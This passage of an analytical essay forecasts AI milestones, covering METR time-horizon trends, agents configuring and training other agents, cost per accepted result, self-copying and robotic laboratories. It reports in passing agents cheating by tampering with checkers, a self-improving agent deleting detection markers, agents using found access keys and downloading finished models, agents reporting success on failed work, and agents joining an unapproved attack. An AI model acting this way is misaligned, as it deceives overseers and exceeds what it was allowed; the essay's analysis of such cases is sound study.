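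Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon is almost the same as on the original tasks, but its 80 per cent horizon rises from 27 minutes to 49. The 50 per cent horizon is now six times the 80 per cent horizon, compared with almost eleven times before and about three times in Ord's model. The curve is still flat, though less so than with the original figures.

METR and others have given three main estimates of how fast the horizon doubles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024. The January 2026 release gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series and 89 days for models released since 2024. These estimates predate the March correction, which lowered the newest models' horizons most and would probably lengthen the 89-day estimate somewhat.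 Later estimates are mostly close to four months.

The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks, though the straight line was roughly right outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This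 can't explain the recent acceleration, which came after models had passed the easy range. By the table's figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, while models were moving through that range, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

### The date of a working month

If the trend continues, the time until an agent's horizon reaches 167 hours is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(167/*h*), where *h* is now the horizon at which the count starts. From 16 hours, that takes about 3.4 doublings. From Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, it takes about 5.8. Counting from mid-March 2026 gives these dates:

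| Doubling time | A working month at 50% | A working month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (before the correction) | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | about May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7 months (before the correction) | March 2028 | July 2029 |

Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 delays the milestone by seven to sixteen months, but every date still falls before the end of 2031. By this calculation, the milestone would fall after the window only if the horizon took more than a year to double.

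METR defends the exponential trend because it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the extrapolation also assumes that the starting figures are right, that the trend continues to task lengths nobody has tested, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to the projects people want done.

### Few long tasks, few people

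To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left to put an upper limit on the estimate. Its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is about 3.5 doublings, slightly more than separate 16 hours from a working month. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy". Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

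Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can also change the estimate a lot. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons at the time. Many were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which require skills that AI companies train their models for. A model that solves one or two more such tasks gains a noticeably longer horizon, even if it has not improved at long tasks in general.

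Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to be timed doing them. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, this would cost roughly $2.3 million before any agent attempted the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, does add much longer tasks. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that their lengths are estimates, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

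The human times for the existing tasks are also uncertain. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of people. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that shifts the dates by about five months. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The reanalysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the trend itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, its estimated lengths for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and the doubling time is wrong.

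METR acknowledges that its human completion times are imperfect. It thinks they are probably longer than someone who does such work every day would need, because its contractors start each task without prior context. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50 per cent standard. He argues that a graph based on even odds of success doesn't address reliability, which has been the main problem with these systems. METR replies that a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because those at 50 and 80 per cent do. This is weak support, since both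 horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. METR has a sound practical reason for not publishing a 99 per cent figure, but without one nobody knows how long a task agents can do as reliably as an employer would want.

### One model, three horizons

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimate of the model's 50 per cent horizon depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the program that checks the result. The estimate was 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours under a more lenient treatment, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

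The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 4.6 doublings. On the lenient count, by June 2026 an AI system already had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that would take a person more than a working month. On the strict count, the same system did worse than Opus 4.6 had done four months earlier.

For the milestone, the strict rule is closer to what a customer would want, because an agent that fakes a month's work has delivered nothing. But it is probably too harsh as a measure of ability. An agent that finds a shortcut may never try to do the task properly, so a failing score doesn't show that it couldn't have. Long tasks presumably matter most here too, because if an agent cheats on even a few of them, the upper end of the curve depends on the scoring rule.

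### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential growth in those fields, although their time horizons differ greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. That fits with the Remote Labor Index, where agents failed at most freelance projects even though the typical one takes a person less than two working days.

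The software tasks are also neater than most software work. Witkin lists differences that METR has acknowledged: a program can score every task, none involves interacting with other agents, and few involve limited resources or penalties for mistakes. METR found that agents do worse on its messier tasks. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, since code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge into a product.

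In its November update, METR tested models on some work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on work that a program can check, as Newsroom America explains, but not so easily on work where success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction. A month-long project usually contains several such decisions, and a bad one early on can waste the rest of the month.

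OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the midpoints of these two ranges gives a rough estimate of how long a real task agents can complete at a given success rate. At 50 per cent success, the task length rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At 80 per cent, it rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, but this result is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two ranges.

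Still, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam finds the gap is growing.

Some of this gap depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer takes. Dividing Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes by ten gives 19 minutes, which is close to his figure for OpenAI. But that model dates from the spring, and the October data should reflect half a year of further progress, so familiarity with the code explains much of the gap but not all of it. If researchers also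 give agents harder work as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length will understate the progress. Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

If the forecast starts from 16 minutes in October 2026, a working month is 9.3 doublings away. The horizon would reach it in November 2029 if it doubles every four months, and in March 2032, just outside the window, if it doubles every seven. If the 80 per cent horizon on real work is growing as slowly as the rough fit suggests, it would reach a working month far later than 2031.

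### The Bun port

Some projects done by AI agents already look much longer than any of these horizons. In 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The port covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Nobody timed a person on the same job, but at 500 finished lines a day, an engineer would need about 1,070 working days, more than four years.

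The port is strong evidence that agents can complete a very large amount of connected programming work under favourable conditions. A port is unusually favourable because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so the agents have few decisions to make about the goal and can compare the two programs' behaviour as they work. Different agents can also translate much of the code at the same time, file by file. By METR's definition, work that divides this easily is closer to many shorter tasks than to a single four-year task, although fitting the translated parts together is itself a long task.

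An engineer supervised the port, which counts against treating it as work the agents did alone. Supervision might mean reading a daily summary, or noticing on the third day that the agents have misunderstood something basic and sending them back. Such a correction would take few of the total hours but contribute much to the success. As with Fable 5.2's operating system, one success also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. That would require counting the ports of similar size that other teams attempted and abandoned.

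### Indicators of a month's unaided work

The most direct evidence would be an independent test in which an agent succeeds on at least 80 per cent of several dozen tasks that took skilled people about a month each. With 30 tasks and an observed success rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so an agent would need to score considerably higher to show clearly that its true rate is at least 80 per cent. The result should also hold under the strict treatment of cheating. If a model's horizon can still be either 11 hours or 270 hours depending on how cheating is counted, the test can't settle the question.

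Signs that are easier to check should appear earlier. One is a rise in the 80 per cent horizon when evaluators measure it directly on many tasks near that length, rather than infer it from a curve that results on the longest tasks can skew. Another is progress on work that has no answer key. It would be a small example of this if METR's staff adopted an evaluation that an AI system designed, and an informative one because the models' success rate in November was zero.

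Company records could show progress on real projects. The longest tasks for which OpenAI has published results take four to eight hours, and agents succeeded at them about a third of the time in October. The milestone would be near if OpenAI, or preferably several companies, reported 80 per cent success on tasks of a week or more, along with how often people stepped in. It would also help to know how the researchers chose the tasks.

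Cost is another indicator, since an agent that does a month's work but spends far more on computing than a person's monthly salary meets the milestone only technically. METR has begun to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each one per cent gain in speed. Six AI models spent up to $10,000 a run on the same problem, and their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. A month of skilled work at the same hourly rate costs about $25,000, so the best model's horizon would have to be nearly eight times as large to match it.

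## Creating and running agents cheaply

The third milestone requires an agent to set up and direct other agents for a small fraction of what it would cost to have people do the same work. By late 2026, setting up an agent cost almost nothing, and running one was often cheap. The whole job could also be cheap if a computer could check the result, but if a person had to check it, the reviewer's time could easily cost more than the agent's work.

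"Creating an agent" can mean five different things. Some of them leave the underlying model as it is, while training changes its weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. A reasonable threshold for each would be:

| What "creating an agent" means | What is new | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring an agent from a description | Instructions and tools | A person who can't program describes an ordinary office job, and nine times out of ten the agent does it as well as one a specialist set up. |
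| Starting subagents during a task | Temporary helpers | Given only a goal, a lead agent divides the work, and its team delivers acceptable results for less than a single agent or a group of people would. |
| Searching for better agent designs | The harness | The search finds a design that beats the best human-made one on tasks it never used, and the savings exceed the cost of the search. |
| Training another model | The weights | An agent turns a raw model into a general assistant at least as good as the one its developer made from it. |
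| Copying itself to new machines | Another running copy | Without help, a system starts a working copy on a machine nobody gave it and keeps the copy running. |

The milestone is mainly about configuring agents and starting subagents. Design search and training affect how good the agents can become, and self-copying matters mostly because it affects whether people can still control them.

### Configuring an agent from a description

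A new agent can be little more than a text file. *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, from mcp.directory, describes a subagent as a separate conversation with its own standing instructions, list of permitted tools and context window (the text a model can take into account at once). The file also specifies the subagent's model, which can be cheaper than the main agent's.

A model configures an agent from plain language by writing that file. Suppose a shop owner types, "Every Friday, remind customers who haven't paid." The model turns this into detailed instructions, selects the mail and accounting tools, sets a schedule and asks for access. The hard part is handling what the owner left out, such as whether to remind a customer who is disputing the bill. A good model should ask about this before switching the agent on, as a specialist would.

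Companies already sell tools that create agents, such as the preview feature for Gemini 4 Carbon. To find out how often the resulting agents do their jobs, someone would have to compare them with agents that specialists configured for the same jobs.

### Dividing work among subagents

A lead agent has to divide the work among subagents, then check and merge the results. It writes each subagent a brief stating what to produce and which files it may change. Each subagent starts with an empty context window, so it can read a long log and return a one-page summary without filling the lead agent's window. But its only information about the task comes from its brief and files. Newer models need less prompting to delegate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 hands work to subagents without being told to.

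Merging subagents' work is harder than collecting finished parts. One subagent may write a program that stores file sizes in bytes, while another writes a program that reads them as kilobytes. Both programs pass their own tests but fail when combined. The lead agent therefore has to test the whole product repeatedly, as well as the parts.

Checking becomes more important as the team grows. Suppose a subagent gets each part right with probability *p*, and a checker catches a share *c* of the faulty parts and sends them back until they pass. If the checker never rejects good work, the probability that a finished part is right is

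*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If each part has a 95 per cent chance of being right (*p* = 0.95), a checker that catches 90 per cent of faults raises the chance that a 20-part project is entirely right from 36 per cent to 90 per cent. For a 1,000-part project, the chance is only about 0.5 per cent with the same checker, and 59 per cent with one that catches 99 per cent of faults. Tests that run the code can be this thorough, but a reviewing agent may well miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code if both are built on the same model.

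Whether a team beats a single agent also depends on how well the task divides. According to Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic reported that subagents working in parallel scored 93.3 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, beating every single-agent version. Several agents can search different websites without interfering with each other. In bookkeeping, where every entry has to agree with the same ledger, subagents did not improve Claude Fable 5's score. Large groups of agents have also coordinated in ways nobody had approved. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

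Anthropic's operating-system project shows how large such a team can get. Claude Fable 5.2's subagents wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. According to Mediasat, the resulting system includes file storage, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* adds that Claude is built into the system. A fault in almost any core part can stop a computer from starting, so a system that boots is good evidence that the team merged at least those parts correctly.

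A single agent can also get that far, though. Suiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how the older Claude Fable 5 wrote a kernel, the core of an operating system, in one continuous run. It produced about 5,100 lines of code, and the kernel booted after about 38 minutes of active work. Suiche's follow-up, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, reports that eight more days of work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, expanded the project until it could load real Windows drivers and run real Windows programs. The thousand subagents therefore added breadth, and the important question is how well the many parts work beyond starting up.

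The public evidence doesn't answer that. Mediasat and TechRadar relay Anthropic's account, and neither reports that anyone outside the company ran the system, read its code or tested its security. They also don't say how often the engineer stepped in or how closely the code follows existing open-source systems, which any capable model would know well. The claim that Fable 5.2 builds controls and flags results that don't reproduce on long runs also comes from Anthropic.

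Outsiders could check another of Anthropic's projects much more easily. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The work took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. Once a mathematician has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the theorem and that the agents added no assumptions, Lean can check the rest. On a related test with the largest team size, the model's score rose from 21 to 35 per cent, according to thezvi.

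This fits the observation in *The rise and fall of Fable* (Nouri, 2026) that largely hands-off teams do best on isolated problems with very clear success criteria, such as making code run faster on graphics processors. The threshold for subagents is probably close or already met on such problems. The operating-system project and the Fermat proof provide no comparable evidence for projects whose quality a person has to judge.

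### Searching for better agent designs

A harness has many parts that someone has to choose, including the instructions, the tools, the order of steps and the rules for retrying. Instead of leaving this to an engineer, a program can generate and test many designs. Hu, Lu and Clune introduced an influential version in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). Their search repeats a short cycle:

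1. A "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores.
2. It writes a new agent as a computer program.
3. The search runs that agent on a set of practice tasks.
4. The new design and its score go into the archive.

Because the designs are ordinary code, the search can in principle find any arrangement a programmer could write. The best designs beat the strongest hand-made ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a mathematics test. But the agents ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by later standards, which made many more errors that a good harness could correct than later models do.

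In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edited its own harness while the model inside stayed fixed. The system kept an archive of working versions, including some that scored poorly, because a weak version could lead to a much better one several changes later. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

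The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. The improved design also helped when the researchers ran it with other models, so the gains were not specific to one model. The search was expensive, at roughly $22,000 for one run on SWE-bench. The scoring also has to be secure. In a separate experiment on agents that falsely claimed to have used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect those false claims.

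Systems from 2026 extend the search to more of the process. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *RSI-Prime* that the Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed procedure for proposing changes, while Hyperagents makes that procedure editable. Self-Harness looks for weaknesses in an agent's failed runs, proposes a repair to the harness and keeps it only if regression tests show that it hasn't broken something else. Dream-RSI builds simulators from past searches so that the system can practise exploring before spending money on real trials. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list these three 2026 systems in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, alongside Evo-Bench and HarnessDev, two new tests of how well models can improve a harness.

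Evo-Bench is the most directly relevant to the threshold because it controls for the underlying model's ability and for overfitting, in which a design succeeds only on the tasks used in the search. Without these controls, a design may score higher only because the search fitted it to those tasks.

### Training another model

Developers build an AI assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text, then use post-training to make it answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the second stage on their own. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven tests on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. It had internet access but was given no starter code or training data. The tests cover mathematics, science,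 programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short programs. The agent first tried to train it on 203,178 examples, but training timed out at 38 per cent. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. The trained model would not load until the agent found and downloaded a missing file. It then scored 28.7 per cent, up from zero before training, and another round of training raised that to 37.3 per cent. The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the processor.

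The overall score averages results across the four base models and then across the seven tests, with each test weighted in proportion to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official models are the developers' own post-trained versions, so tests count for more if that post-training raised their scores only a little. An AI judge looks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets only the base model's score.

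| Who did the post-training | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | Official results, in Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 in a specialised harness | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

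The gap between agents and developers has roughly halved since March, but part of the early progress was easier than it looks. In March, the base models scored 18.1 without any training when testers showed them a few worked examples. The later scores are well above that. The later tests also had stricter protection against cheating, which was needed because some agents in the March runs had trained on the test questions, downloaded finished models or used access keys they found to generate data without permission.

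Results also vary widely around the average, depending on the task. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94.4 per cent at choosing the right function and arguments for a tool, while the developers' models scored 85 per cent. On competition mathematics, they scored 7.5 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for the developers' models. Agents seem to be good at teaching a small model a format, which takes few examples, and much worse at teaching it difficult reasoning.

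*TrainExplorer* attributes some of the remaining gap to poor experimental method. Agents tend to keep their first training strategy and adjust its details, and they often change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. Its harness gives an agent more than 300 research papers to draw strategies from and allows only one component to change per experiment. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 in this harness, compared with 31.7 in the ordinary Claude Code harness. Removing either feature lowered the result on the smallest base model by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

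Researchers have also begun to train models to train other models. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice environments from published research and other test collections, recorded stronger models working in them, and trained a smaller model on the best recordings. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 29.95. Zheng and colleagues raised GLM-5.3's score from 36.6 to 48.2 by training it on 350 complete recordings. They used a newer version of the test, with one base model and six tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. In both cases people designed the procedure, and the trained systems improved smaller models, not themselves. A model that edits its own weights would be an example of recursive self-improvement.

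Anthropic has claimed a larger success outside this test. According to its *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, Claude Mythos 5 needed only high-level human input to train a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not yet published the results when it made the claim.

Even an agent that scored 51.1 on PostTrainBench would not have met the threshold for training. Agents make a separate model for each test, while a developer has to make one model that does well on all seven tests and on everything else its users want. Rank and colleagues caution against reading too much into wins on single tests for this reason. A fair test would give the agent a base model and judge the one assistant it returned on tasks the agent didn't know about in advance.

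### Copying itself to new machines

A person who has a model's files and suitable hardware can easily copy it. An AI system meets the threshold for self-copying only if it does everything itself, including obtaining a machine, putting the software and weights on it, and keeping the copy running after someone tries to stop it. An agent whose copy still sends requests to the original company's servers hasn't fully copied itself, because the company can cut off access.

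The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that models were getting better at simplified versions of many of these steps, but judged that they were unlikely to complete the whole process under real conditions. That assessment predates the models of late 2026, so it isn't evidence that the threshold is still out of reach for them. Even if a system succeeds at separate steps, it may not have reached the threshold, because failing one step is enough to prevent a working copy.

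### The cost of an accepted result

An agent is cheap only if its finished work is cheap, including the attempts that fail. If one run costs *R*, a person's review of it costs *V*, and the result is acceptable with probability *s*, then

cost per accepted result = (*R* + *V*) / *s*

An agent with a success rate of *s* needs 1/*s* attempts on average to complete a task, and each attempt adds the cost of a run and a review. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent, that the reviewer recognises every failure and that failures do no other harm. The true cost is higher if, for example, the agent sends a wrong payment before anyone notices.

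Suiche's kernel provides token counts for an example. The run used about 407,000 output tokens, 11,000 new input tokens and 27.5 million cached ones. Cached tokens are text that the model has already processed. There are so many of them because the harness resends the history of the conversation at every step. GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices per million tokens are $8 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. If Astra used the same number of tokens, the run would cost

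0.407 × $40 + 0.011 × $8 + 27.5 × $0.40 ≈ $27.37

Without the discount for cached text, the same run would cost about $236.

At $150 an hour for a skilled reviewer, $27.37 pays for just under 11 minutes. Any longer review costs more than the run.

| Review per attempt | Cost per accepted result at 50% success | At 90% success | Share spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55 | $30 | 0% |
| 10 minutes | $105 | $58 | 48% |
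| 1 hour | $355 | $197 | 85% |
| 10 hours | $3,055 | $1,697 | 98% |

Ten hours is a reasonable time to review 5,100 lines of operating-system code that other people will depend on. With that much review, halving the review time would cut the total cost by almost half, whereas halving the token price would cut it by less than 1 per cent.

Automatic tests can also reduce the cost. If they catch every failed attempt at negligible cost, a person needs to review only the successful one, and the formula becomes *R*/*s* + *V*. With a 50 per cent success rate and a ten-hour review, the cost falls from $3,055 to $1,555. This is one reason hands-off teams do so well on problems with clear success criteria. But the saving depends on tests being able to detect agents' failures, and Zapier's earlier models reported success in most of their failed attempts.

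The more expensive model can also be the cheaper choice once review costs are included. A test series on the website of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, gives models three attempts at each of 21 programming tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 attempts, at a total cost of $75. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 45, for $17.85 (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Before review, each successful attempt therefore cost $1.29 with Fable and $0.40 with Flash. Fable becomes cheaper per accepted result once reviewing an attempt costs more than about $2.86, which is little more than a minute of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour.

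The formula also shows when a search for a better design pays for itself. Suppose each attempt costs $10, including review, and the search raises the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on SWE-bench. The cost per accepted result falls from $50 to $20, so a $22,000 search pays for itself after about 730 results. A large software company reaches that number quickly, but a small office may take years, and a new model may make the design unnecessary before then.

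For the milestone, "a small fraction" of human cost might mean a tenth. Suppose the reviewer earns as much as the person who would otherwise do the work. Even if tokens are free, reviewing each attempt can then take at most *s*/10 of the time that person would need, where *s* is the agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds at a 40-hour job 90 per cent of the time, checking each attempt can take at most 3.6 hours. Agents can therefore be this cheap only if their work is much quicker to check than to do, or if they are reliable enough for people to check only a sample.

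### How fast agents are getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The median was 50.

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. A newer model may cost a tenth as much per token but use five times as many tokens, so a task costs half as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) instead compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. It estimated that more efficient algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3, and that cheaper hardware and competition between companies accounted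 for the rest.

The cost of completing a task can also fall quickly for reasons other than, mainly, cheaper tokens. AISI tested two versions of Astra, released less than three months apart, on its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The median cost per successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, had failed every attempt at the same test.

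The newer model cost less almost entirely because it finished sooner. Median run times fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Dividing the costs by these times gives about $10 an hour for the older model and $11 for the newer one. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so fewer failures don't explain the difference. However, a set-up error gave them more access to the simulated network than AISI intended, and a single test can't establish a yearly rate. The costs include no human review, because success depended only on whether a model reached the target.

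Competition can lower the price further for tasks that several models can do. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task on individual cybersecurity tasks that the compared models solved reliably, while the freely downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. This more than fiftyfold difference applies only to tasks that no longer require the best model.

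Customers may not spend less, because they also start to buy work that was previously impossible. thezvi attributes Fable 5.2's nine-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench essentially to higher spending. The operating-system project was probably expensive too. A thousand agents working nonstop for eight days at $11 an hour each would cost about $2.1 million, though many of the subagents may have run only briefly. That may still be far less than a team of engineers would charge, but confirming it would require the actual bill and the cost of checking the code.

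### Indicators of cheap agent creation

The best evidence would be a company's full accounts for a type of work it had handed to agents, including failed runs and the hours people spent on review. The milestone would be close if the cost per accepted result stayed below a tenth of the human cost for a year, in several kinds of work, and auditors found no more errors than before. A fall in token prices alone would be a weak sign, especially if review hours stayed the same.

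An independent evaluator could test subagents by giving a lead agent 20 unfamiliar projects and comparing its team with a single agent on the same budget. The evaluator would have to report every project, including those the team abandoned. A useful early sign would be a team that kept its advantage on work such as bookkeeping, where the parts depend heavily on one another.

Progress in configuring agents would be evident if office workers who can't program kept using agents they had set up themselves and specialists could not improve those agents much. In design search, the sign would be a harness that still beat human-made ones after developers replaced the model inside it. In training, it would be a single assistant made by an agent that matched the developer's version on all seven PostTrainBench tests and on others the agent had not seen.

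Evaluators should test self-copying in closed environments, where they can see whether a system completes the entire process without help. A real case outside a laboratory would also show that a system can copy itself, but by then the copy would already be running on someone else's machine.

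## Control of robotic laboratories

The fourth milestone requires an AI system to choose experiments, direct the machines that carry them out and use the results to choose the next ones. By late 2026, AI systems had done this for narrow problems in a few laboratories built for automation, where people supplied the materials and kept the equipment running. They could not yet run an ordinary laboratory, which has instruments from many makers and requires much manual work.

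The claim that an AI "runs a laboratory" can refer to any of five levels of work:

| Level | What the AI system does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposing | Suggests an experiment | All the laboratory work |
| 2. Instructing | Turns a written plan into commands for particular machines | Running and supervising the machines |
| 3. Running | Operates a fixed automated line from start to finish | Choosing the experiments, loading materials, repairs |
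| 4. Choosing | Selects the next experiment from the results of earlier ones | Setting the goal, loading materials, repairs |
| 5. Working at an ordinary bench | Sets up unfamiliar equipment, handles materials, notices faults and fixes them | Setting the goal |

A system can work at a high level and skip a lower one, for example by choosing experiments for machines that people have programmed. The milestone requires the first four levels in one system, and level 5 determines how many laboratories could use it. A reasonable threshold at each level is success in nine out of ten attempts, on experiments that the system's makers did not pick. Most published results are single demonstrations, which show the level a system can work at but not how reliably it does so.

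### The loop of a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out, with the results fed back to the software. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built one to study brewer's yeast. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them* describes its loop:

1. **Hypothesis.** A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical rules that fit them. Combined with chemical measurements, the rules produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose some that involved five of these.
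2. **Protocol.** A language model designed the tests, such as which amino acid to add to yeast under which chemical stress, within the limits of the equipment.
3. **Translation.** The model turned each plan into instructions for the machines.
4. **Execution.** Robots moved the liquids, grew the yeast and took samples.
5. **Measurement.** Instruments tracked the yeast's growth, and a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules largely by their mass, analysed the cells' chemistry at the end.
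6. **Update.** The software used the results to refine its next questions.

One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The system worked at levels 1, 2 and 4, and at much of level 3, where people still did some of the physical tasks.

The Chalmers team used the logic program rather than the language model to find the hypotheses because language models can make unsupported claims, which is a serious weakness in software that controls experiments.

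Many laboratories also let older optimisation software choose the next experiment. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make the materials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. After each measurement, an algorithm adjusted the ingredient proportions, temperature or reaction time. This is level 4 work on a fixed line, within a range of recipes that scientists had set.

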